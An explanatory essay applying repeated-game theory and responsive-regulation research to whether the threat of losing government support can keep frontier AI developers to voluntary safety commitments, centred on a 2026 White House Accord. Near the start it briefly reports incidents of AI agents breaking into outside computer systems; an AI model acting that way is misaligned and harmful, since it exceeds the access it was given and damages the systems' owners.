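# Can the threat of losing government support sustain voluntary AI safety commitments?

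## What are voluntary AI safety commitments, and why is each model release a new test of them?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises by AI developers, in public or in writing, to take safety measures that no law requires. Developers here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train and release the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Most of the promises concern what a company does around a release: testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, letting outsiders test it, and protecting it from theft. Courts will not enforce these promises as they would a contract, so developers need some other reason to keep them. One possible reason is that the government could withdraw its support, which means anything officials can give or withhold at their discretion, such as contracts,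 permits, early access, legal protection, lighter supervision or a public endorsement.

Since 2023 developers have made four main sets of promises to the United States, Britain and their partners.

| Date | Parties | Promise | Stated reward | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House under President Biden; seven companies, with eight more in September | Internal and external testing before release; protection of the model's parameters; public reports on capabilities and limits | None | None |
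| 21 May 2024 (Seoul) | British and South Korean governments; sixteen companies | A published safety framework with thresholds of intolerable risk; no development or release of a model whose risks the company cannot keep below them | None | None |
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, working with its British counterpart; OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release | Feedback on safety improvements | None made public |
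| 29 September 2026 | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of controls and audits | None | None |

The last two columns are nearly empty. In 2023 the companies said only that they intended to keep to their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. At Seoul they promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Developers have an uneven record of keeping their promises. The testing agreements come closest to offering a reward, since the developer learns what the testers found, but that is little inducement to a company that doesn't already want a safer model.

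### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, broke into outside computer systems. In June, the president had already ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

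Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The first is internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and in use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the faults they turn up. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the internal and external reports and makes sure the company acts on them. The companies also agree to meet regularly to work out common standards.

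There is no penalty for failing to do any of this. The Mondaq analysis lists the other gaps: no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certificate, no qualifications for the auditors, no duty to publish what they find, and no rule about what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball noted at the time, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it.

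The closest thing to a sanction is one sentence towards the end, in which the signatories acknowledge that the four layers might one day become law. That hint is weakened by the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in which the companies also commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Those words could be read as a firmer promise or as an argument that a law is unnecessary.

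Some supervision came later, when the president announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under four senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until the middle of February 2027, to complete its work. It is meant to coordinate federal policy and write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which falls short of an enforcement role.

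The Accord got its first deadlines when members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and Reuters quoted the resulting White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent board committee is to meet to review compliance. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due in December. None of these deadlines has passed yet.

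The commitments are not equally firm. According to the White House statement, the companies "agreed" to the team and the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim" to hold the board review. Neither news report mentions a consequence for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It does in one respect, because outsiders can tell when a company has missed a deadline to hire an auditor, while a promise to hire one at some point is very hard to break.

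### How often the choice comes round

A company forms a team, hires an auditor and holds a first committee meeting only once. Keeping its commitments is harder, and it has to do so again with every model, when the launch date is close and the auditor or the internal team has found an inconvenient problem.

OpenAI, for example, is a party to all four sets of promises and released six major models in a little over eleven months: GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, o3 on 16 April, GPT-5 on 7 August, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. That is about one every ten weeks, not counting smaller models and openly downloadable ones. After further versions of GPT-5, the company began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 28 September, the day before the Accord, it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, according to Associated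 Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

At each model release, managers face much the same decisions: how long to test, how early to give a government institute access, whether the risks are below the company's own threshold, and whether to wait for a fix. The promise made in 2023 or 2024 does not settle any of these in advance, so a company can honour it for five releases and drop it at the sixth.

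Keeping a safety commitment puts a developer at a disadvantage, most visibly by delaying releases. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to run more safety tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but released it on 5 August, about three weeks late. That delay is nearly a third of the average gap between the six releases above, and a model earns most while it is the newest on the market. Tests also take up staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Developers may also lose revenue by withholding features. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and some customers would presumably have paid for the answers.

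Only part of this burden comes from the promise. A developer would do a good deal of testing anyway, because customers dislike dangerous products and injured people sue. The promise adds only what the company would not otherwise have accepted, such as an extra week before release or a withheld feature. This added burden varies a lot between releases. It is small when the tests find nothing and large when they find a problem, which is when the promise matters to the public.

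### The same choice, again and again

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard way of describing such a situation. Suppose a street musician plays every Saturday under the awning of a café, whose owner lets him have the spot as long as he plays softly. The spot is worth £30 a Saturday to him, and playing softly costs him £10 in tips because fewer passers-by hear him. Loud music drives the owner's customers away, and she has told him she will turn him out for good if he plays loudly.

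If there were only one Saturday, the musician's promise would be worthless, because he already has the spot and would play loudly for the extra £10. But the two of them face the same choice every week, and each can react to what the other did before, which makes this a *repeated game*. He has to weigh an extra £10 today against the £20 (£30 less £10) that he would clear on every later Saturday.

The value of those later Saturdays depends on *discounting*, which means giving a future gain less weight than a present one. Suppose he gives each Saturday 0.9 times the weight of the one before. Next week's £20 is then worth £18 to him today, the following week's is worth £16.20, and the whole endless series adds up to £180, so he plays softly. Now suppose he will probably leave town soon, so the weight is only 0.2. The series is then worth £5, less than the £10 he can grab today, so he plays loudly,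 even though he is as honest as before.

An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. If the musician is patient enough, his plan "I play softly as long as I have the spot" and the owner's plan "I lend him the spot as long as he plays softly" make an equilibrium. But so do "I play loudly whenever I get the chance" and "I never let him play". The owner has no reason to lend the awning to someone who is sure to be loud, and the musician has no reason to play softly if the owner will refuse him next week whatever he does. Repetition makes it possible for people to keep such a promise, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

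All of this assumes that the owner would actually make him leave. Suppose that even a loud musician brings in more coffee drinkers than he drives away. If he broke his word, she would lose money by turning him away the next Saturday, and he knows this, so he plays as loudly as he likes. A *credible threat* is one that the person making it would still prefer to carry out when the time came.

In the café analogy, the musician stands for an AI developer and each Saturday for a model release. Playing softly stands for safety measures, the awning for government support, and the owner for the regulator, the part of government that deals with the developer. The analogy is imperfect because the owner can hear a trumpet for herself, while a regulator may never learn that a company cut a test short. Also, the tips for playing loudly don't grow tenfold from one Saturday to the next, as the reward for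 a more capable model might between releases.

### Lost support, lost reputation and a threatened law

Losing the awning is an example of losing support. Two other forces may keep a developer to its word, and accounts of voluntary commitments often don't distinguish among the three. Wildeford, for instance, argued that backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action, and that this implicit threat gives companies a strong incentive to keep their commitments, provided that governments and the public are paying attention. That argument combines at least two mechanisms, which can fail for different reasons.

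To withdraw support, an official has to decide to take a particular thing away from a particular company. A broken promise damages a company's reputation without any such decision, because customers, employees, investors and officials who see it expect less of the company's next promise. At least one signatory of the Accord had this audience in mind. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a post that The Western Journal reproduced that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

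A threatened law works differently because a legislature has to pass it, and it then binds every developer. So a company that breaks its word exposes its rivals to the law as well as itself, and they can't earn an exemption by keeping their own promises. A legislature also can't easily switch a law on and off from one model release to the next, as an agency might with a contract. Existing law also puts some pressure on companies. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what its peers do, and Wildeford pointed out that a widely kept voluntary commitment can therefore become the standard for everyone. But that requires a lawsuit, and usually someone who has already been harmed.

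The Accord gives developers no government support that could be withdrawn, so only reputation and the prospect of a law remain to hold them to their commitments. Trump is unlikely to push for such a law. Hours before the signing he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, as Associated Press reported, and Duball described the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Developers that break their commitments may face more pressure from legislators, including those in the states, than from the president. Crowell & Moring point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes many of the Accord's principles, and to existing state laws, including one in Illinois that provides for safety audits and new ones in California that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

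## When does the threat of losing support keep a developer to its word?

The Accord doesn't offer developers government support in return for keeping their promises, but a government could. It might give them contracts or quicker permits for as long as they kept their safety commitments, and stop after a breach. We can mostly use the café bargain to work out when the threat of losing that support would be enough, but we also have to allow for the regulator missing a breach and for the government ending its support for unrelated reasons.

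### The basic model

At each release, the developer starts with support worth b, then either keeps its promise or breaks it. Keeping it costs c, which covers only the burden the promise adds. If the developer breaks its promise, there is a probability q that the regulator detects the breach and acts on it, which ends the support for good. Otherwise the support continues. A developer without support drops the safety measure and gets a payoff of zero.

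The developer gives the next release a weight of δ relative to this one, just as the musician gave next Saturday's takings a weight of 0.9. At each release, there is also a chance h that the government stops honouring the bargain regardless of what the developer does, perhaps because a new administration dislikes it. The effective weight on the next release is therefore β = δ(1 − h). For example, if δ is 0.95 and h is 0.05, β is about 0.90.

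Let V be the value to the developer of an intact bargain, counted from now on. A developer that keeps its promise gets b − c at this release. At the next one it is in exactly the same position, which is worth V again but carries a weight of β:

V = (b − c) + βV

Solving for V gives

V = (b − c)/(1 − β)

Now suppose that the developer breaks its promise once. It gets the full b at this release. With probability 1 − q nobody acts and it still has a future worth βV, and with probability q it has nothing. Its total is b + (1 − q)βV, compared with (b − c) + βV if it had kept its word. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

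βqV ≥ c

The left-hand side is what the developer can expect to lose in the future from a breach, and the right-hand side is what the breach saves today. Because every release is the same in this model, a developer that gains nothing from one breach also gains nothing from a series of them, so this comparison is enough to tell whether it will keep its word.

A firm that faces an ordinary legal penalty makes a similar calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a one-off version, in which a firm complies if doing so costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the sum of the penalty and the loss that follow detection. In the bargain over support, βV takes the place of that sum. A legislature can double a fine, but a regulator can't take away more than the developer expected to gain from the bargain. Losing support is therefore a small penalty whenever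 the bargain is poor or the developer cares little about the future.

Substituting V into the condition and rearranging gives β ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)). The thresholds below use b = 15 and c = 10, which are illustrative values in arbitrary units.

| Share of breaches the regulator detects and acts on (q) | Lowest β at which the developer keeps its word |
|---|---|
| All | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.80 |
| A fifth | 0.91 |

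With β = 0.9, the bargain is worth 5/0.1 = 50 to the developer, 45 of which comes from future releases. A breach saves 10, so the threat works as long as the regulator catches at least 22 per cent of breaches (10/45). That required detection rate is fairly encouraging, given that a breach saves the developer twice what it earns per release.

The result is sensitive to b. If the value of support falls by a fifth, from 15 to 12, the developer gains only 2 per release, V falls from 50 to 20, and the regulator has to catch 56 per cent of breaches. If b is no larger than c, even a very patient developer has no incentive to keep its word. The model also holds c constant, so it overstates how sustainable the bargain is if the reward for cheating grows from one release to the next.

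A developer's cost of capital is one measure of its patience. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled pollution control as a repeated game between an agency and a firm. He took a cost of capital of 20 per cent a year to mean that a firm gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before. OpenAI's six major releases came about ten weeks apart, and the same discount rate applied over ten weeks gives δ of about 0.96. On these figures, ordinary financial impatience isn't the obstacle to keeping commitments, even if half of all breaches go unnoticed. β would fall below 0.80 only if the government had more than about a one-in-six chance of abandoning the bargain at each release.

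Releasing models more often raises β but also lowers b. If support is worth a fixed sum per year, a developer that releases twice as often gets half as much support per release, and it must still test each new model.

### How long must support stop?

Permanent withdrawal is the harshest penalty in this model. Once support is gone, the developer has no reason to keep its promise and the government has nothing left to threaten. A single false alarm would also permanently end a good bargain. The government could instead suspend support for T releases and then restore it.

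A punishment need not last forever. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes an earlier proof by Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein in which the other players punish a cheat only long enough to cancel the gain from cheating. In the example, with β = 0.9 and certain detection, the penalties must add up to at least 10.

A suspended developer also drops the safety measure, so it loses b − c = 5 on each release without support, rather than the full 15. The first lost release has a present value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. With a two-release suspension, the developer loses 8.55, which is less than the 10 it saves by cheating, so it would still cheat. With a three-release suspension, it loses about 12.2 and would be better off keeping its word.

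Three releases take about seven months at OpenAI's pace. The suspension must be much longer if the regulator is likely to miss the breach. If the regulator catches half of breaches, the developer's losses from the suspension must add up to 20, which takes six releases, or more than a year. If it catches a quarter, the suspension must last 21 releases, or about four years, which is longer than many officials stay in their jobs. If it catches a fifth, no suspension is long enough, because the developer's expected loss is only 9 even if support is withdrawn permanently.

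A government that used this penalty would do better to set the suspension's length in model releases than in months. A six-month suspension might cover only one release in a slow year, and the developer could time its breach to take advantage of that.

### Tit-for-tat

Suspension penalizes the developer in this example but also releases it from its promise while it is suspended. Tit-for-tat enforcement removes that release. The regulator starts by cooperating and then responds to what the firm did in the previous round, becoming strict after an evasion and lenient again after the firm has complied.

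Scholz illustrated it with two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and its local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at a lower cost. In the other, the two sides fought in court for years. He estimated rough annual figures for both cases and added two hypothetical ones, in which one side cooperates and the other takes advantage.

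| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

If they meet only once, then whatever the agency does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and whatever the firm does, the agency gets another 25 tons by being strict. So the firm evades and the agency is strict (bottom right), although both would prefer the top left. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which both sides end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best for itself.

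Under tit-for-tat, evading saves the firm $1 million this year, but the agency will be strict next year, and a firm that wants to return to good terms must then comply anyway, at a cost of $4 million instead of $2 million. So evasion is worthwhile only if the firm gives next year's costs less than half the weight of this year's. Scholz put the actual weight at 0.8, so nearly every firm in his example should comply.

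The same rule works well in the b and c example. A developer caught breaking its promise must keep it at the next release without support, and its support then resumes. It loses the full 15 at that release instead of the 5 it would lose under a simple suspension, so the penalty is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 today. One release of this penance is therefore enough, whereas the suspension had to last three. The developer would accept the penance because it costs 10 and restores a bargain whose future is worth 45. The public goes without the safety measure at one release, compared with four under the suspension.

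But such a short penalty works only if the regulator catches about 74 per cent of breaches, because the expected loss is 13.5 times q. Permanent withdrawal requires catching only 22 per cent, so a regulator that detects fewer breaches needs a longer penalty.

Scholz cited two kinds of evidence that tit-for-tat works: experiments with human subjects, and computer tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod matched strategies against one another. The tournament matches lasted about 200 rounds, which would take 38 years at one AI release every ten weeks. A government and a developer would therefore have far fewer rounds in which to recover from a bad start.

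A more serious difference is that Scholz's firm was under a legal duty, so an agency that lost patience could insist on the equipment the law required. An AI developer that breaks a voluntary commitment has broken no law, so the regulator can only withdraw its support. The order of moves is the same in AI as in pollution control, but with a weaker penalty.

### Why a mild first response can work

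In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) built on Scholz's result by adding a range of penalties. They argued that a regulator with a single drastic sanction is often powerless. For example, if an agency can only punish a television station by taking it off the air, the station knows the agency will hardly ever do it, because the public would find the penalty excessive for all but extraordinary offences.

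*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of enforcement measures. The regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. For AI developers, the lower steps might be a private complaint and a pause in new contracts, and the top step might be complete exclusion from government support.

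A developer interested only in money will respond to a complaint if ignoring it leads step by step to the permanent loss of support. Suppose it skips tests that would have cost it 10, and the regulator only tells it to run them now, at a cost of 8. Refusing would save the developer 8 but put nearly 45 at risk, so it runs the tests. It has still gained 2 from its breach, but suspending support for a single release, which costs it 4.5, is enough to make the breach unprofitable.

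A warning that demands nothing would fail, since a developer that cares only about money would commit one offence if it went unpunished. A developer might also delay complying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms that can negotiate over compliance have reason to hold out even when complying would be worth the expense. They answer that holding out must itself move the firm up the enforcement pyramid.

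The approach suits some AI commitments better than others. A developer can publish a missing safety report late with little harm done, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If it launched a model three weeks early to beat a rival, it keeps the lead. The first response has to be stronger when a breach is harder to undo.

Ayres and Braithwaite had another reason for starting gently, which is not in the model. Braithwaite had interviewed managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that many did expensive things to comply with the law even when they ran almost no risk of punishment. Inspectors who treated such people as cheats tended to lose their goodwill. They also lost information, because staff told friendly inspectors about problems that head office had refused to fix. An AI company's own employees are the ones who know that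 a test was cut short, so a regulator they trust might have a higher q than a more aggressive one.

A mild approach still depends on a believable threat. Scholz quotes Chester Bowles, who estimated from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that about 20 per cent of firms will comply with any rule and 5 per cent will always disobey. He thought the remaining 75 per cent would comply only if the threat to that 5 per cent was convincing. This is one official's impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that how a government treats the first developer to break its word will affect the others.

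The evidence for the pyramid as a whole is thin. Ayres and Braithwaite report a study of 96 Australian regulators that found a group of agencies, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They called these agencies "benign big guns" and argued that the heavy penalty at the top allows a regulator to be gentle at the bottom. But they conceded that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that the strategy is more likely to succeed where regulators have the capacity to bring law and morality into line. If a developer's staff think a test is pointless, a penalty for skipping it may only annoy them.

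Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation, moves up to rules that firms write and the state enforces, and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. Voluntary AI commitments are at the bottom, and a binding law would move the whole industry up.

### What the folk theorem promises

The musician and the café owner had two equilibria, one with soft music and one with no bargain at all. The *folk theorem* shows that repeated games usually have many more. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin proved for two players, any outcome can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if it gives each player more than the worst the other can force on them and the players are patient enough.

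This is only limited good news for a government that wants developers to keep their promises, because many other patterns of behavior can also be equilibria. With β = 0.9, the developer might keep its promise only at every second release, and the regulator might accept this because half the safety measures are worth more to it than the support it provides. The developer would prefer this arrangement to full compliance. The theorem does not determine which of the two will occur or show how to move from a bad equilibrium to a good one. That depends on expectations, precedent and hard bargaining.

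The theorem also describes what happens as patience becomes very high. Whether a given developer is patient enough depends on b, c and q, so the thresholds in the table are more useful than the general result.

The bargain fails if everyone knows which release will be the last it covers. Suppose the tenth release is the last. The developer will break its promise then, since it has no later support to lose. The regulator can foresee this, so it has no reason to offer support for the tenth release. That leaves the developer with no later support to lose at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier release, back to the first. An uncertain end does far less damage. If the bargain has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each release, it will probably cover the next one too, and the only effect is a somewhat lower β.

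This is a problem for temporary bodies. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to complete its work, enough time for one or two releases at OpenAI's pace. If the task force alone promised support, a developer would know almost from the start which round would be the last, so a permanent agency would have to take over the bargain.

In practice, people often cooperate in games with a known end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge, and theorists have found two explanations. A threat can remain credible if each player suspects that the other might carry it out even at a loss, since both then have a reputation to protect. Cooperation can also last if a single round has more than one equilibrium, because the players can then threaten to finish on the worse one. Neither explanation narrows the possible outcomes much. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can obtain any outcome the endless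 game allows by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other.

### What counts as a breach

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides agree on what counts as a breach, even when the regulator fails to notice one. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its proof that sufficiently patient players can sustain an agreed contract through repetition alone, if the contract defines compliance and defection for each player and public signals reveal any violation at the end of each round.

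*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the result to games in which players see only imperfect public evidence of what the others did. The main condition is that the evidence must help to distinguish one player's misconduct from another's. Suppose that a government institute fails to find a dangerous ability before a release. If this is equally likely whether the developer gave the institute too little access or the institute did careless work, the failure doesn't show which of them is to blame.

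An agreement between a developer and a regulator is a *relational contract* if it rests only on the value of continuing it. It lasts as long as each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Gibbons and Henderson (2016) used such contracts to explain why good management practices are slow to spread between companies, even when competitors understand how they work. They argued that a relational contract has to solve the problems of credibility and clarity. The condition βqV ≥ c addresses the developer's credibility. A developer can satisfy it and still fall out with the regulator because the two understood the promise differently.

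Suppose a developer promises "external testing before release" and gives an institute access to a model for five days. The regulator expected a month, so it suspends support. The developer believes it kept its word and the regulator broke the bargain, so it gives no access next time. Under tit-for-tat, each side now has grounds to punish the other, and neither thinks it started the quarrel. Even before any quarrel, a regulator unsure whether five days is a breach may let it pass, which lowers q, and a developer that fears losing support by accident has less reason to earn it.

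Existing commitments give developers a lot of room to define what counts as a breach. At Seoul, the companies agreed to respect thresholds of intolerable risk that they would set themselves, and the six signatories of the Accord are to write their own minimum internal standards. A developer that can change these thresholds or standards may be able to avoid ever breaching its commitment.

More detail would help, up to a point. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that detailed rules invite firms to look for loopholes, which the state closes with further rules. They also warned that rules go out of date fastest where technology changes quickly. Flexible enforcement is attractive because nobody can list every good safety measure in advance. Dates and durations are the easiest details to specify. A promise of thirty days' access for a named institute leaves little room for dispute, although it doesn't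 guarantee good tests.

Writing down what the parties have agreed would also help. In Scholz's successful California case, the firm sent the agency formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by telephone. Neither side was certain that the other was sincere. The arrangement worked, but if it had failed, there would have been little on record to show who had broken it.

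### Published models of the bargain

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no model of this exact bargain, in which a developer keeps or breaks a voluntary promise over many releases and a regulator decides each time whether to continue its support. Economists may have written one in working papers that the searches did not cover. The model above should be read as standard theory applied to a new case.

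The closest dynamic models do not include a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without government intervention. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and firms decide whether to keep to that pace or race ahead. Faster progress in safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour restraint. Under certain conditions on discounting, however, the only equilibrium outcome for firms that start at the safety threshold is to race for ever. This result is a reason for caution in applying the folk theorem, which assumes that players face the same game in every round. When each round changes the starting point for the next, the cooperative equilibrium may not exist.

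*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise has two rivals and no government. Each player chooses between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe choice costs 1 and moves the player one step forward, an unsafe choice moves it a step and a half, and the final prize is 100. A breach saves only c in the basic model, but here it also moves the player faster towards a prize worth 100 times the cost of a safe choice. A regulator's threatened penalty would have to outweigh both gains.

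Other models give government a different role. The regulator in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) adjusts its rules and audits as simulated firms learn to exploit them. It enforces requirements and has no support to withdraw. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) takes a legal minimum level of safety as given and does not include the government as a player. A weak minimum can make a developer invest less in safety than it would with no regulation. A well-chosen one can leave both companies in the model better off and the technology safer, because it commits them to something neither would have done alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies agreements between countries to restrain AI. It notes that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, but it does not solve the model for that case or for one in which governments and their domestic developers respond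 to each other.

Another group of models concerns trust. According to *Trust or Check?* (2026), earlier evolutionary models of AI governance, in which successful strategies spread through a population, had concentrated on single encounters between users and developers. The paper models a repeated relationship, but still between users and developers rather than between developers and a government. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) comes closer because it includes a regulator, who plays ten rounds with a user and a developer. Language models played all three parts, and repetition changed the choices of the GPT-4o players, which settled on a mixture of strategies. This is evidence of how language models play games, but only a weak guide to what a company would do with billions of dollars at stake.

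The basic model assumes that a regulator who detects a breach will act with some fixed probability, q. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) bears most directly on this assumption. In its evolutionary model of users, developers and regulators, regulators need an incentive to regulate well. Trustworthy AI emerges either if governments recognise and reward good regulators and the system isn't too risky for users, or if users base their trust on how effective the regulators are and regulation doesn't cost too much. Without some such incentive, q could be close to zero even when everyone can see the breach.

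## What support can a government withhold, and how much is it worth?

The bargain can work only if support is worth more to the developer than the commitment costs (b > c). The basic model's example assumed this, with b at 15 and c at 10. Nobody has published real values, but rough arithmetic gives an idea of how much support it would take.

Delay is probably the largest part of c. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios put OpenAI's rate close to $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If a company earning $65 billion a year delays a model by three weeks, and the model would have added 5 per cent to its revenue, the company loses about $190 million in sales.

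If every release needed such a delay and the regulator caught half of all breaches, support would have to be worth about $230 million per release (with β = 0.9), or $1.1 billion a year for five releases. If only one release in five needed the delay, about $400 million a year would be enough. These totals are only a rough guide, because the 5 per cent figure is a guess and lost sales aren't the same as lost profit.

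| Support | Who controls it | Does it depend on safety conduct? | How fast can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | The Defense Department | Only as far as the contract says so | Days to months |
| Legal weight of a safety audit | California's courts | Partly, through an optional audit | Officials can't withdraw it |
| Lighter supervision under the EU Code of Practice | European Commission | Yes | Probably months |
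| Permits, power and land | Federal, state and local authorities; utilities | No | Slowly, and hardly at all once a site is running |
| A place in the federal review scheme | White House, National Security Agency and other agencies | Unclear, because the terms are secret | At once |
| Permission to give foreigners access to a model | Commerce Department | It did in one case, loosely | The same day |

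### Public contracts

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic each now take in roughly that much every day. The $200 million is a maximum, and each developer has to do the work to earn it. To reach the bottom of the range above, the department would have to pay each developer $400 million a year, nearly all of it profit.

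A contract has some value beyond the money, since it can lead to classified work and reassure other customers. A company that loses the government's favour can also lose more than the contract. After a failed renegotiation, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

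Contracts can include safety terms, but these usually concern the product the government is buying. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer could meet that standard for the Pentagon's version of a model and still cut short the tests on the version it sells to other customers.

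### Legal protection in California

A developer that fears lawsuits might value legal protection more than sales to the government. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify AI models as acceptably safe. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could then have escaped liability by showing that its model was certified, an affirmative defence that the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield".

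Legislators weakened the shield and then removed it, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. A later draft offered only a rebuttable presumption: a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, has neither provision. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. No developer has to hire one. If a developer does and someone later sues it for harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

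A complete defence against a legal claim is worth much more to a developer than an audit that slightly lowers its chance of losing. Suppose the claim is for $1 billion and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of losing. A complete defence would be worth $100 million to it. An audit that lowers the chance of losing to 8 per cent would be worth $20 million, less the auditor's fee.

The final law also gives the state less to withdraw. Under the early version, the private body could have decertified a model that no longer met its requirements, and the developer would then have lost its defence against claims for later injuries. That is close to the threat in the basic model, although a private body would have carried it out. Under the final law, the agency can suspend an auditor's designation but has no similar power over a developer.

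### Lighter supervision in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, links a benefit to safety conduct more directly. Signing is voluntary, but most of the Code covers duties that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, imposes on developers anyway. The European Commission says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers that prove their compliance in other ways. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, so they don't have to justify a method of their own.

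The Commission's AI Office also said that, for the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not carried out all of them immediately. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

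A signatory that ignored the Code would therefore lose its easier treatment and still have to obey the law. It would be in the same position as the polluting firm in Scholz's model. The Commission would probably respond in stages, sending more requests for information before opening any formal proceedings.

Lighter supervision is hard to price. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the largest possible fine is almost $2 billion. If signing lowered the chance of that fine by five percentage points in a given year, it would be worth about $100 million, plus any savings on lawyers and paperwork. This falls short of the yardstick and is much less definite than the tax discount British firms get for meeting energy targets.

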